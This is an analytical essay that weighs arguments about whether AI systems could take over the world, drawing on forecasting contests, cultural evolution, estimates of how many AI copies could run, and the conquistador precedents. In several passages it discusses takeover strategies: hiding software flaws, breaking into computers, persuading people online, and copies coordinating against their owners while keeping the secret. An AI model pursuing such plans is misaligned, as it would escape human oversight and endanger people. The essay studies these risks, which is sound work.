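In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman think no major tournament of this kind has taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would no longer contribute anything. Similarly, a human chief executive with AI advisers might do best by accepting all their advice. The human would then be in charge only formally, and a great deal would depend on whether the advisers really have no goals of their own.

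Barak and Edelman reply in part that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. An AI adviser that had found a brilliant strategy could therefore explain it to a less intelligent human. This works less well for a ten-year strategy than for a proof or a computer program, because by their own definition nobody can assess such a strategy with confidence beforehand.

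Another reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage. Barak and Edelman would then have to show that no such strategy exists. That is too much to ask of an essay that argues only about what is likely, but the reader has a point that defenders must guard against every strategy while an attacker needs only one. An AI could look for the rare long plan that doesn't depend on predicting many people, such as hiding a flaw in widely used software and waiting. But it would have to recognise a good plan before trying it, and one failed attempt might get it shut down.

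### Small advantages and short forecasts

Predicting the future only slightly better than its opponents might be enough for an AI to come out ahead if it got enough chances. Suppose it has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent contests. In a single contest, this advantage makes almost no difference. But the probability that the AI wins more than half the contests is about 62% over 100 contests and 89% over 1,000, and over 10,000 it is practically 100%.

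Unpredictability therefore helps the weaker side mainly when everything depends on one event. Fog, for example, improves a smaller army's chances in a single battle. But a trader who is wrong 48% of the time can get rich over many trades, and businesses make thousands of small decisions, so a slight advantage can add up for them too.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer an example. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest such markets. The founder told Alexander he could not do it again on the same scale, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs had begun competing for the rest. The AI's small advantages accumulated until they reached a limit that had nothing to do with its intelligence.

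A takeover looks more like one large gamble than a series of trades, at least in its last stage. In the earlier stages, an AI could repeat small successes, such as earning money or gaining access to computers, but its advantage would accumulate only if it could survive its losses. A trader who loses a bet can place another, whereas people who catch an AI breaking into a bank are unlikely to let it try again.

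An AI also wouldn't need to foresee every step toward its goal. The captain of a sailing ship can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead, but can cross an ocean with a three-day forecast that is updated every morning. A captain with better three-day forecasts will usually arrive sooner. An AI could likewise pursue a very distant goal in short steps, revising its plan whenever something went wrong.

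The biggest gap in the argument from long horizons seems to be that most successful people with distant goals don't follow the elaborate long plans that Barak and Edelman show to be fragile. They collect money, allies and skills that will be useful whatever happens, and take opportunities as they come. Barak and Edelman could answer that each of these steps is short-term, so humans with short-term AI could match it. That is a good answer if people have tools as strong as the AI's and know they are in a contest, but it neither requires nor shows that intelligence is useless for distant goals.

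### What forecasting contests have found

In 2022 Barak and Edelman could only guess how AI would compare with good human forecasters. There is now plenty of evidence on how they compare when forecasting weeks or months ahead.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. In spring 2026 the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. For a yes-or-no question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

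100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to yes. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for six seasons:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
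| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Other contests have had similar results. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer, forecasters on the site had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute had last collected the superforecasters'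 predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with the AI systems' predictions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes forecasting bots.

These results imply that Barak and Edelman's curve must flatten later than a few months out for the kinds of question on Metaculus. If skill had stopped mattering by then, the bots couldn't have been 20 points behind in 2025. At 18 months, knowledge still seems to help with at least one subject, the progress of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had predicted that progress better than superforecasters had, though both groups underestimated it.

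Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists quoted by Alexander, predict that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Their claim goes further than Barak and Edelman's, since it applies to forecasts made months ahead as well as years ahead.

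The bots' scores rose quickly and then nearly stopped rising at the human level, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But two seasons are too few to show a plateau, and the spring score had a margin of error of more than three points either way. Alexander expected in July to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two. Even a low ceiling might leave room for valuable gains. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he argues that gains of perhaps four to twelve percentage points on prediction markets could have enormous practical value.

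### From forecasting to planning

Besides predicting what will happen, a planner has to know what would happen if it did one thing instead of another. Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, points out that people can predict a system well without understanding it. If voters elect the opposition because they are already angry about the economy, a forecaster might correctly predict that a bad economy will follow the opposition's victory. That does not show that keeping the opposition out would have prevented the slump.

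AI seems to be weaker at questions of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if X, then what" questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect steady improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This is a clever way to study planning, though a game has fixed rules and far fewer people than a country.

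There is very little evidence about plans or forecasts that span years, whether made by people or by AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded research on forecasting, noted that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few hand-picked successes or failures. A proper test would require collecting many forecasts and then waiting ten years or more, and today's AI systems have not existed long enough for that.

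Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They may agree because all three are skilled, or because all three started from the simple rule that such changes rarely happen, and the outcome of one question in 2040 won't be enough to tell which explanation is right.

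## Individuals, groups and copies

Test scores and chess ratings measure individual minds. Grace thinks people owe most of their power to the society they live in, so individual minds are the wrong place to look for its source. That would also explain why clever people rarely rule, since one person's cleverness matters very little compared with what millions of others have worked out and passed on.

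Grace imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence living in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from the other side of the ocean. Intelligence produced much of what Bob has, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also has banks, phones and the internet to help him cooperate with strangers. The best Alice could hope for was an occasional gathering of several tribes.

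Extra intelligence doesn't help Bob's cleverer neighbours much either. Someone twice as smart as Bob can't use technology that is twice as good. They may earn more and buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but Grace thinks geniuses today live much like other people.

On this view, an AI only as smart as one person, with no society to draw on, would get about as far as Alice did. A somewhat smarter AI would still fall far short of a whole society. If a new kind of weapon takes a hundred thousand people several years to build, as the atomic bomb did, then expecting a slightly better mind to build it alone is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Grace therefore doubts that a small number of superhuman AIs would rapidly take over the world.

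### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

Grace cites *The Secret of Our Success* by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich for the claim about human history, while admitting to not having read it. Henrich argues that people came to dominate the planet through "collective brains", groups whose members learn from one another over generations, rather than through innate intelligence. People alone in the wild often can't find food or build a shelter.

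Some of his evidence comes from lost explorers. In 1854 Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant, led a party of 27 into the jungle of Panama, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When the party's fishhook broke, they could no longer catch fish, and they failed to make the spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Strain's men were experienced, motivated and presumably about as intelligent as the Cuna, but they lacked the Cuna's knowledge of how to survive in that jungle.

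Some of this knowledge is hard for even a very clever person to rediscover. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and is made safe by long soaking and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who tasted the roots halfway through might sensibly skip the remaining steps and slowly poison the family. Following custom protects people better here than reasoning does. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions before reaching their familiar forms.

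Individual reasoning still matters. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), participants made virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time, but the participants' own ability to reason played an important part in the innovations. Groups multiply the value of individual ability, but if their members couldn't reason at all, they would have nothing to pass on.

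### Small children against apes

If shared knowledge explains human success, people should differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but had never been to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what somebody was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

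| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks and about twice as good at the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which later make everything else possible, including mathematics. They also mention that people may instead specialise in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions, since the children did better than the apes on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause.

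In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) list this experiment among several they consider unfair to apes. The children had lived all their lives among people who point at things, whereas the chimpanzees came from sanctuaries. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the only two apes that had grown up in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also object that none of the apes, which were 3 to 21 years old, was the same age as the children.

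The difference in age also makes the even score on the physical tasks weaker evidence. A toddler who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee will later far surpass it, and this experiment doesn't show how much of that gain comes from schooling and how much from brain growth. The physical tasks may also be too crude to detect differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. Ravens also do about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

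Kalan and Tennie (2026) explain in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* that researchers now largely agree that all the great apes have cultures, and argue instead about how human culture differs. Still, no chimpanzee tradition has produced anything like a factory. The experiment moderately supports the idea that learning from others is a large part of the difference.

The cultural account is hard to use against fears of AI because learning from others is also a mental skill. If it was the skill that put humans ahead of chimpanzees, a machine that absorbs people's knowledge faster than any human would be ahead of us in the ability that mattered most.

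### Clever people and clever countries

Patel makes the case for groups by comparing individuals with nations, using work by the economist Garett Jones. Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that within a country, a person with an IQ 15 points higher earns about 15% more, or perhaps less. Across countries, a 15-point higher average goes with 150% higher productivity. Overcoming Bias' *Hive Mind* quotes Jones's summary of his early work, in which he estimated that IQ mattered about six times more for nations than for individuals. That estimate roughly matches the 2011 figures, because multiplying productivity by 2.5 is about the same as raising it by 15% six and a half times in succession.

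Jones suggests four reasons why intelligence might benefit a whole country more than the person who has it. Higher-scoring people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for factories and equipment. They cooperate more in experimental games that the same players repeat. They are more likely to vote for policies that Jones thinks make countries richer. Finally, some valuable products are so delicate that one mistake ruins them. Small chances of error compound over many steps, as they do in a long plan, so a difference in accuracy that is hard to notice in one worker can greatly change a factory's output. If a product takes 100 steps, workers who get each step right 99% of the time make a working product 37% of the time, nearly three times as often as workers who get each step right 98% of the time (13%).

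Part of the gap between people and nations may be an illusion. Bet On It's *A Swarm of Thoughts on Hive Mind* points out that IQ predicts job performance much better than it predicts pay. If employers keep pay fairly equal within a country, wages will understate how much more the most able workers produce, and Jones's paradox becomes much smaller.

The national averages are a bigger problem. Jones takes them from databases compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and two co-authors, and admits that some of the underlying studies tested whichever classrooms were convenient. Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024) covers the retraction of a paper that had used these data to link national IQ to infectious disease. Jones had cited that paper as a sign that the data were gaining acceptance. Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, is asking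 journals to retract other papers that use the database. She says in Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* that the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever". Stone notes that the estimates for Singapore rise from 97 to 123, and suggests enormous margins of error as one explanation.

Jones says that international tests of mathematics and science show a similar pattern, though for fewer countries, so the correlation may well hold without Lynn's data. But even with better data, the correlation wouldn't show that high scores make countries rich, because wealth could be raising the scores. Jones describes how lead, arsenic and poor nutrition lower children's scores, and rich countries are better at preventing all three.

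Immigrants provide better evidence for the importance of groups. Jones reports that the average wages of immigrants to the United States from different Asian countries differ by only about 20% to 30%. The countries they left differ far more in productivity. Much of what a person can produce evidently depends on where they are, whether or not the average IQ of the people around them is the reason.

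Patel cites Richard Trevithick as an individual who gained little from his own ability. Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, and in 1804 one of his locomotives pulled a load of iron along a Welsh tramway. He died poor in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel argues that together they helped it build an empire. Coal, ships and banks also helped, so one country's success can't show how much its engineers contributed. Still, the example shows that an invention can change the balance of power between countries without making its inventor powerful.

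Patel concludes from this that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and that a single AI won't out-think the world. One reader replied that outcompeting and out-thinking are hard to tell apart, since Amazon beats its rivals partly by thinking hard, as an organisation, about its supply chain. That seems right. If "intelligence" can mean the intelligence of an organisation, the fact that physicists don't run the world is weak evidence about whether a very large organisation of AI systems could.

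### What an AI inherits

A language model starts out much more like Bob than like Alice. Its training data includes a large part of what people have written on every subject, which is more than any human has time to read. Strain's men would have greatly valued a companion who had read everything published about the plants of Panama.

But not all human knowledge is written down. Grace notes that people also learn by copying habits and customs, and that a factory's owner can use its designers' work without understanding it, while a reader of the internet may never find that work. The manioc cook's knowledge might be equally hard to find in a book if the cook can't say what the toasting is for. Grace still guesses that AI systems will easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

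A person's power also depends on what society lets them do. Bob can open a bank account, sign a lease and vote, but an AI that knows everything Bob knows may not be allowed to do any of these things. Its owners may also keep whatever it earns.

### A country in a datacentre

The more important part of the reply is that one AI can be run as many copies. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, sets aside superintelligence and supposes that each AI is only about as capable as a skilled person working from home. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever develops one has enough computers to run a great many copies.

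Karnofsky's estimate rests on a single division. Suppose that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Then the computing power that went into training could instead run copies for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. It is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

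Both inputs are rough. Karnofsky took them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy was about ten times higher. With the same training run, that would allow 30 million copies. Karnofsky adds that using all of Cotra's central figures would give a larger total at a later date, because they also assume a larger training run.

Dario Amodei describes a similar picture in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he hopes to build what he describes, but he also fears it. He repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine how a national security adviser would react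 if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* expects fewer copies if powerful AI arrives soon, because companies would have built fewer computers by then. The reader expects enough computers for millions of copies, or at most tens of millions.

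Even a million copies would do a great deal of work, as a purely illustrative example shows. Suppose each copy thinks 10 times as fast as a person and works all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40. The copies then do the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × (168 / 40) = 42 million people.

Forty-two million people is 420 times the hundred thousand in Grace's weapons example. Grace is right to warn against confusing one slightly superhuman mind with a society, but a million copies are not one mind, and Grace says explicitly that the argument doesn't rule out great progress by a large set of AI systems. Amodei's figure of 50 million is close to 42 million, but he may be counting copies rather than the number of people whose work they could do. If he means 50 million copies that each think ten times as fast as a person and never stop, they would do the work of 2.1 billion people.

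### Work that thinking cannot speed up

Converting copies into people assumes that all the work is thinking. Most large projects also involve waiting, for concrete to set, a crop to grow or a patient to recover. If f is the share of a job that nothing can speed up, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In the example above, each copy does 42 hours of human thinking for every hour a person would work, so s is 42. If a tenth of the job can't go any faster, the whole job goes about 8 times as fast. A project that would take people ten years then takes about 15 months, and 12 of those are waiting. Even infinitely fast copies could not go beyond 10 times, because the year of waiting would remain.

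Adding copies doesn't remove this limit, although it lets more projects run at once. With enough patients, a million copies could start a thousand medical trials in the same week, but each trial would still take as long as the disease takes to progress. Amodei says the physical world may limit his country of geniuses. Grace similarly imagines a short golden age of science that is "only lightning fast in areas where thinking was the main bottleneck".

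How much this protects people depends on the plan. A new weapon needs factories and tests, so f is large. Breaking into computers, writing software or persuading people online involves little waiting, so an AI would have a reason to prefer plans that rely on these. Being ten times as fast is also a very large advantage in a contest. While a government took a year to agree on a response, its opponent would do the equivalent of ten years' work.

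### Many minds on one problem

Mathematics suits teams of AI agents unusually well, because it involves almost no waiting and a computer can check the answer. Amodei wrote in his 2026 essay that AI models were already beginning to make progress on unsolved problems.

Grace's remarks about societies include an exception for results that depend on the single best mind, which fits mathematics. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity can't solve a 10 either, however many people try. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best human mathematician, but it has surpassed the whole of society.

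Numbers can still help, though, when finding the key idea is partly a matter of luck, which Grace's scale leaves out. If each of n agents independently has a small chance p of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it about 63% of the time. A group can therefore solve a problem that each member would almost always fail to solve alone, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. This is possible for a proof, which a computer can check, but not for a ten-year political strategy.

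Some mathematical work is closer to ordinary labour, in that a group can divide it up, whether its members are people or copies. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, funded for five years, to write a proof of it that a computer can check line by line. This means filling in an enormous number of small steps, but nobody has to be a better mathematician than Wiles to do it.

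If 50 agents worked on such a task for two weeks without a break, they would put in 16,800 hours. Even at human speed, that is about eight years of full-time work for one person. The reply from copying is therefore most convincing in fields where a computer can check the result. Gaining power would be much harder, because the copies would also have to acquire their own computers and overcome opponents.

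### Do copies cooperate better than people?

Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies working together, an assumption he states at the outset. He also uses it to answer the suggestion that people could defend themselves with their own AI systems. He argues that if AI systems everywhere have different aims from people and are willing to coordinate, the systems meant to defend people would join the other side.

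Copies of an AI may cooperate well because they have no separate careers or children to put first, and one can pass its complete notes to another in seconds. One of Patel's readers called a single AI "already a collective" for reasons like these. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three models. He said "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything.

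Copies of one model can have opposing tasks. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to bargain over a house, each copy should try to get a better price for its own client. Whether the copies would drop their tasks to pursue a common aim depends on the goals training has given them, and nobody can yet reliably determine what those are.

Large groups of copies also have some of the problems of large groups of people. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs, so they can't all talk to one another, and somebody has to decide who reports to whom. More members don't always mean faster progress either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive groups of people worked on improving a paper plane, and the smaller populations improved it most. Derex and Boyd found that large populations did best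 on their task when they were only partly connected. A likely reason is that people who can all see the current best design tend to copy it, and the alternatives disappear.

Copies are especially vulnerable to this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n advisers are equally good and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average opinion is then as accurate as that of

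n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers. A million copies whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about ten independent advisers, which is coincidentally Kokotajlo's number. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the copies different instructions or training, as Amodei expects them to. But the more the copies differ, the less one can count on them to want the same things.

Copies cooperate most easily when people set the goal and a computer can check the work, as in mathematics, because the copies don't have to trust one another. A group plotting against its owners would have no such way to check its members' work, and each member would have to rely on thousands of others to keep the secret. If people caught one copy and learned what had given it away, they could look for the same sign in all the rest.

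## Small groups that gained great power

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the view that an AI could win only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. The view seems natural because humanity would start with nearly all the money, weapons and allies. Kokotajlo had heard the reasoning from Grace and from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, and he later nicknamed one version "The China Argument". China is far more capable than any one person and still can't take over the world, so on this reasoning an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any one person to do it.

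Kokotajlo replies that three small European forces in the early 1500s took large parts of the world with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. He wrote the post after reading Wikipedia articles and says he isn't a historian, so his figures need checking.

### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire. The empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. He returned in 1521 for the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. They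 faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Those last figures make the victory look much less miraculous. Spaniards made up only about 1% of the attacking army. Even taking the lowest figure for the allies and the highest for the Aztecs, the defenders outnumbered the attackers by less than four to one.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He told the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He eventually killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. The Spaniards did not control the whole region until 1572.

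Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, planned to control its trade by seizing the most important ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513 and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is wrong to write that he had completed the plan by 1513.

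| Attack | Attackers | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 460 Portuguese | up to 30,000 | Won the battle but could not hold the port |
| Goa, early 1510 | 1,600 Portuguese, about 5,200 others | over 40,000 in the counter-attack | Took the city, then lost it |
| Goa, November 1510 | 1,680 Portuguese | 8,000 to 10,000 | Captured |
| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 Portuguese, 800 others | usually given as 20,000 | Captured |
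| Aden, 1513 | 1,700 Portuguese, 800 others | unknown | Failed |

The figures for defenders are unreliable, and winners had good reason to inflate them. According to Loureiro's *Historical Notes on the Portuguese Fortress of Malacca (1511-1641)*, a Portuguese prisoner in Malacca reported before the attack that the city had only about 4,000 fighting men, with unimpressive weapons. If he was right, the defenders outnumbered Albuquerque's force by less than two to one.

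### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo lists four handicaps that the conquerors overcame:

- They had a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power.
- Their technology, diplomacy and strategy were better than their opponents', but not by much.
- They knew very little about the places they were invading.
- They fought among themselves. Pizarro's men, for example, fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest.

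Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the victories. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also more cunning because they had done this kind of thing before. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro could also copy Cortés, whom the Incas had never heard of.

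A few months later, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described military takeover as mainly a matter of diplomacy. A conqueror has to persuade people to obey, partly by looking like the leader everyone else is about to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror doesn't have to defeat a whole empire at once.

A force that doubles in size after each victory grows from 500 to 128,000 in eight victories, but it has to win all eight. If it has a 90% chance of winning each fight, it succeeds 43% of the time, and if it has a 50% chance, only about once in 256 attempts. The conqueror therefore needs a reliable advantage in each fight, though that advantage can be small compared with the whole empire. Real conquerors gain allies in larger and less regular steps, and those allies can leave.

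### The dispute over disease

In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett argued that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause, which was disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic, which by some estimates eventually killed 90% to 95% of them. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and two other sons then fought the civil war that weakened the empire just before Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity. Europeans conquered little of it until the late 19th century, when they had quinine to protect against malaria.

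Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would change the conclusion only slightly, because a small force could still take a region 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett thought this greatly understated the damage. He argued that an empire that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because the chain of command collapses and people may be too sick to fight or farm. He added that if disease was the cause, people should draw a different lesson about AI and worry about engineered pandemics.

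Kokotajlo answered that the losses at the time of the conquests were probably closer to half, with later epidemics causing the rest. He thought the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans without small bands of foreigners taking over their governments. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Still, the criticism persuaded him to add a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

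Kokotajlo's case is stronger in Mexico than in Peru because of when disease arrived. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and reached Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain how he got that far. But smallpox struck the capital and killed Moctezuma's successor before the final siege, so nobody can be confident that the siege would have succeeded without it. In Peru, the epidemic came before Pizarro's invasion and probably helped cause the civil war. Without that war, Pizarro would have faced a united empire.

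Albuquerque's campaign doesn't settle the dispute either, because although he won with a small force and no help from disease, he won much less. He held ports, and Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook account, says the Portuguese took nearly all of their main bases from "small and weak states". It also credits their ships, which could outgun and outmanoeuvre local fleets. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that they also faced little competition at sea. According to a review of his book *Empires of the Weak* in New York Journal of Books, the large Asian and African states cared mostly about land and were largely indifferent to the ocean. Albuquerque's campaign is therefore weak evidence that a small force can overthrow an empire, but it does show how a lead in one area can bring control of something valuable, especially if nobody stronger wants it badly enough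 to fight for it.

### Who conquered Mexico?

One of the histories Kokotajlo read was written by William Prescott in the 1840s. Many recent scholars of the conquest have tried to move away from his account. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and says that for centuries scholars asked a misleading question, namely how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The books instead examine why so many different people joined forces and what each of them wanted.

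An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztecs a "blatant falsehood" because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. The historian Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did much to change the popular story, now regrets even the phrase "native allies". In many cases local leaders recruited the Spaniards. Another historian, Stefan Rinke, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. The Tlaxcalans joined that war for their own reasons, and some of the peoples who had paid tribute to the Aztecs were better off afterwards, at least for a while.

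Restall also has a much lower opinion of Cortés than Kokotajlo does. According to HistoryNet, Restall considers him "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky and survived a civil war among the indigenous peoples. If that is right, much of the cunning belonged to the people of Tlaxcala, who used Spanish weapons to destroy an old enemy.

But Kokotajlo also asks why the Spaniards ended up in charge if local rulers were using them. Townsend (2003) argues convincingly in *Burying the White Gods* that the reason was technology in a broad sense, including horses, steel, crossbows, ships, navigation and printing. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or lost to greater numbers fighting alone. Their technology mattered largely because it won them allies and kept them. Mounted men could burn a village before its warriors returned, so its leaders had good reason to make peace. Cortés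 burned more than ten villages in Tlaxcala before the Tlaxcalans sided with him.

Ships mattered even more. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, although Kokotajlo describes Cortés's men as cut off from resupply. When Cortés counted his men that April, he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. During the siege the Aztecs captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards, and many of the allies left. In Cortés's account, the allies came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. They could see that the Spaniards, unlike the Aztecs, would not run out of men.

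The ships also weaken Kokotajlo's thought experiment. Five hundred local warriors with Spanish equipment would have had no way to get more of it, so their failure wouldn't prove that the real conquerors were more cunning.

Townsend also doubts the boldest part of the usual story, in which Cortés seized the emperor, Moctezuma, within a week or so of arriving and ruled Mexico through him for months. Cortés had legal reasons to say this, since he needed Moctezuma to have accepted Spanish rule before the Aztecs fought back. The evidence suggests that Cortés was Moctezuma's guest until April 1520, and arrested him only when the governor's army landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. If so, he acted more out of desperation than masterful planning.

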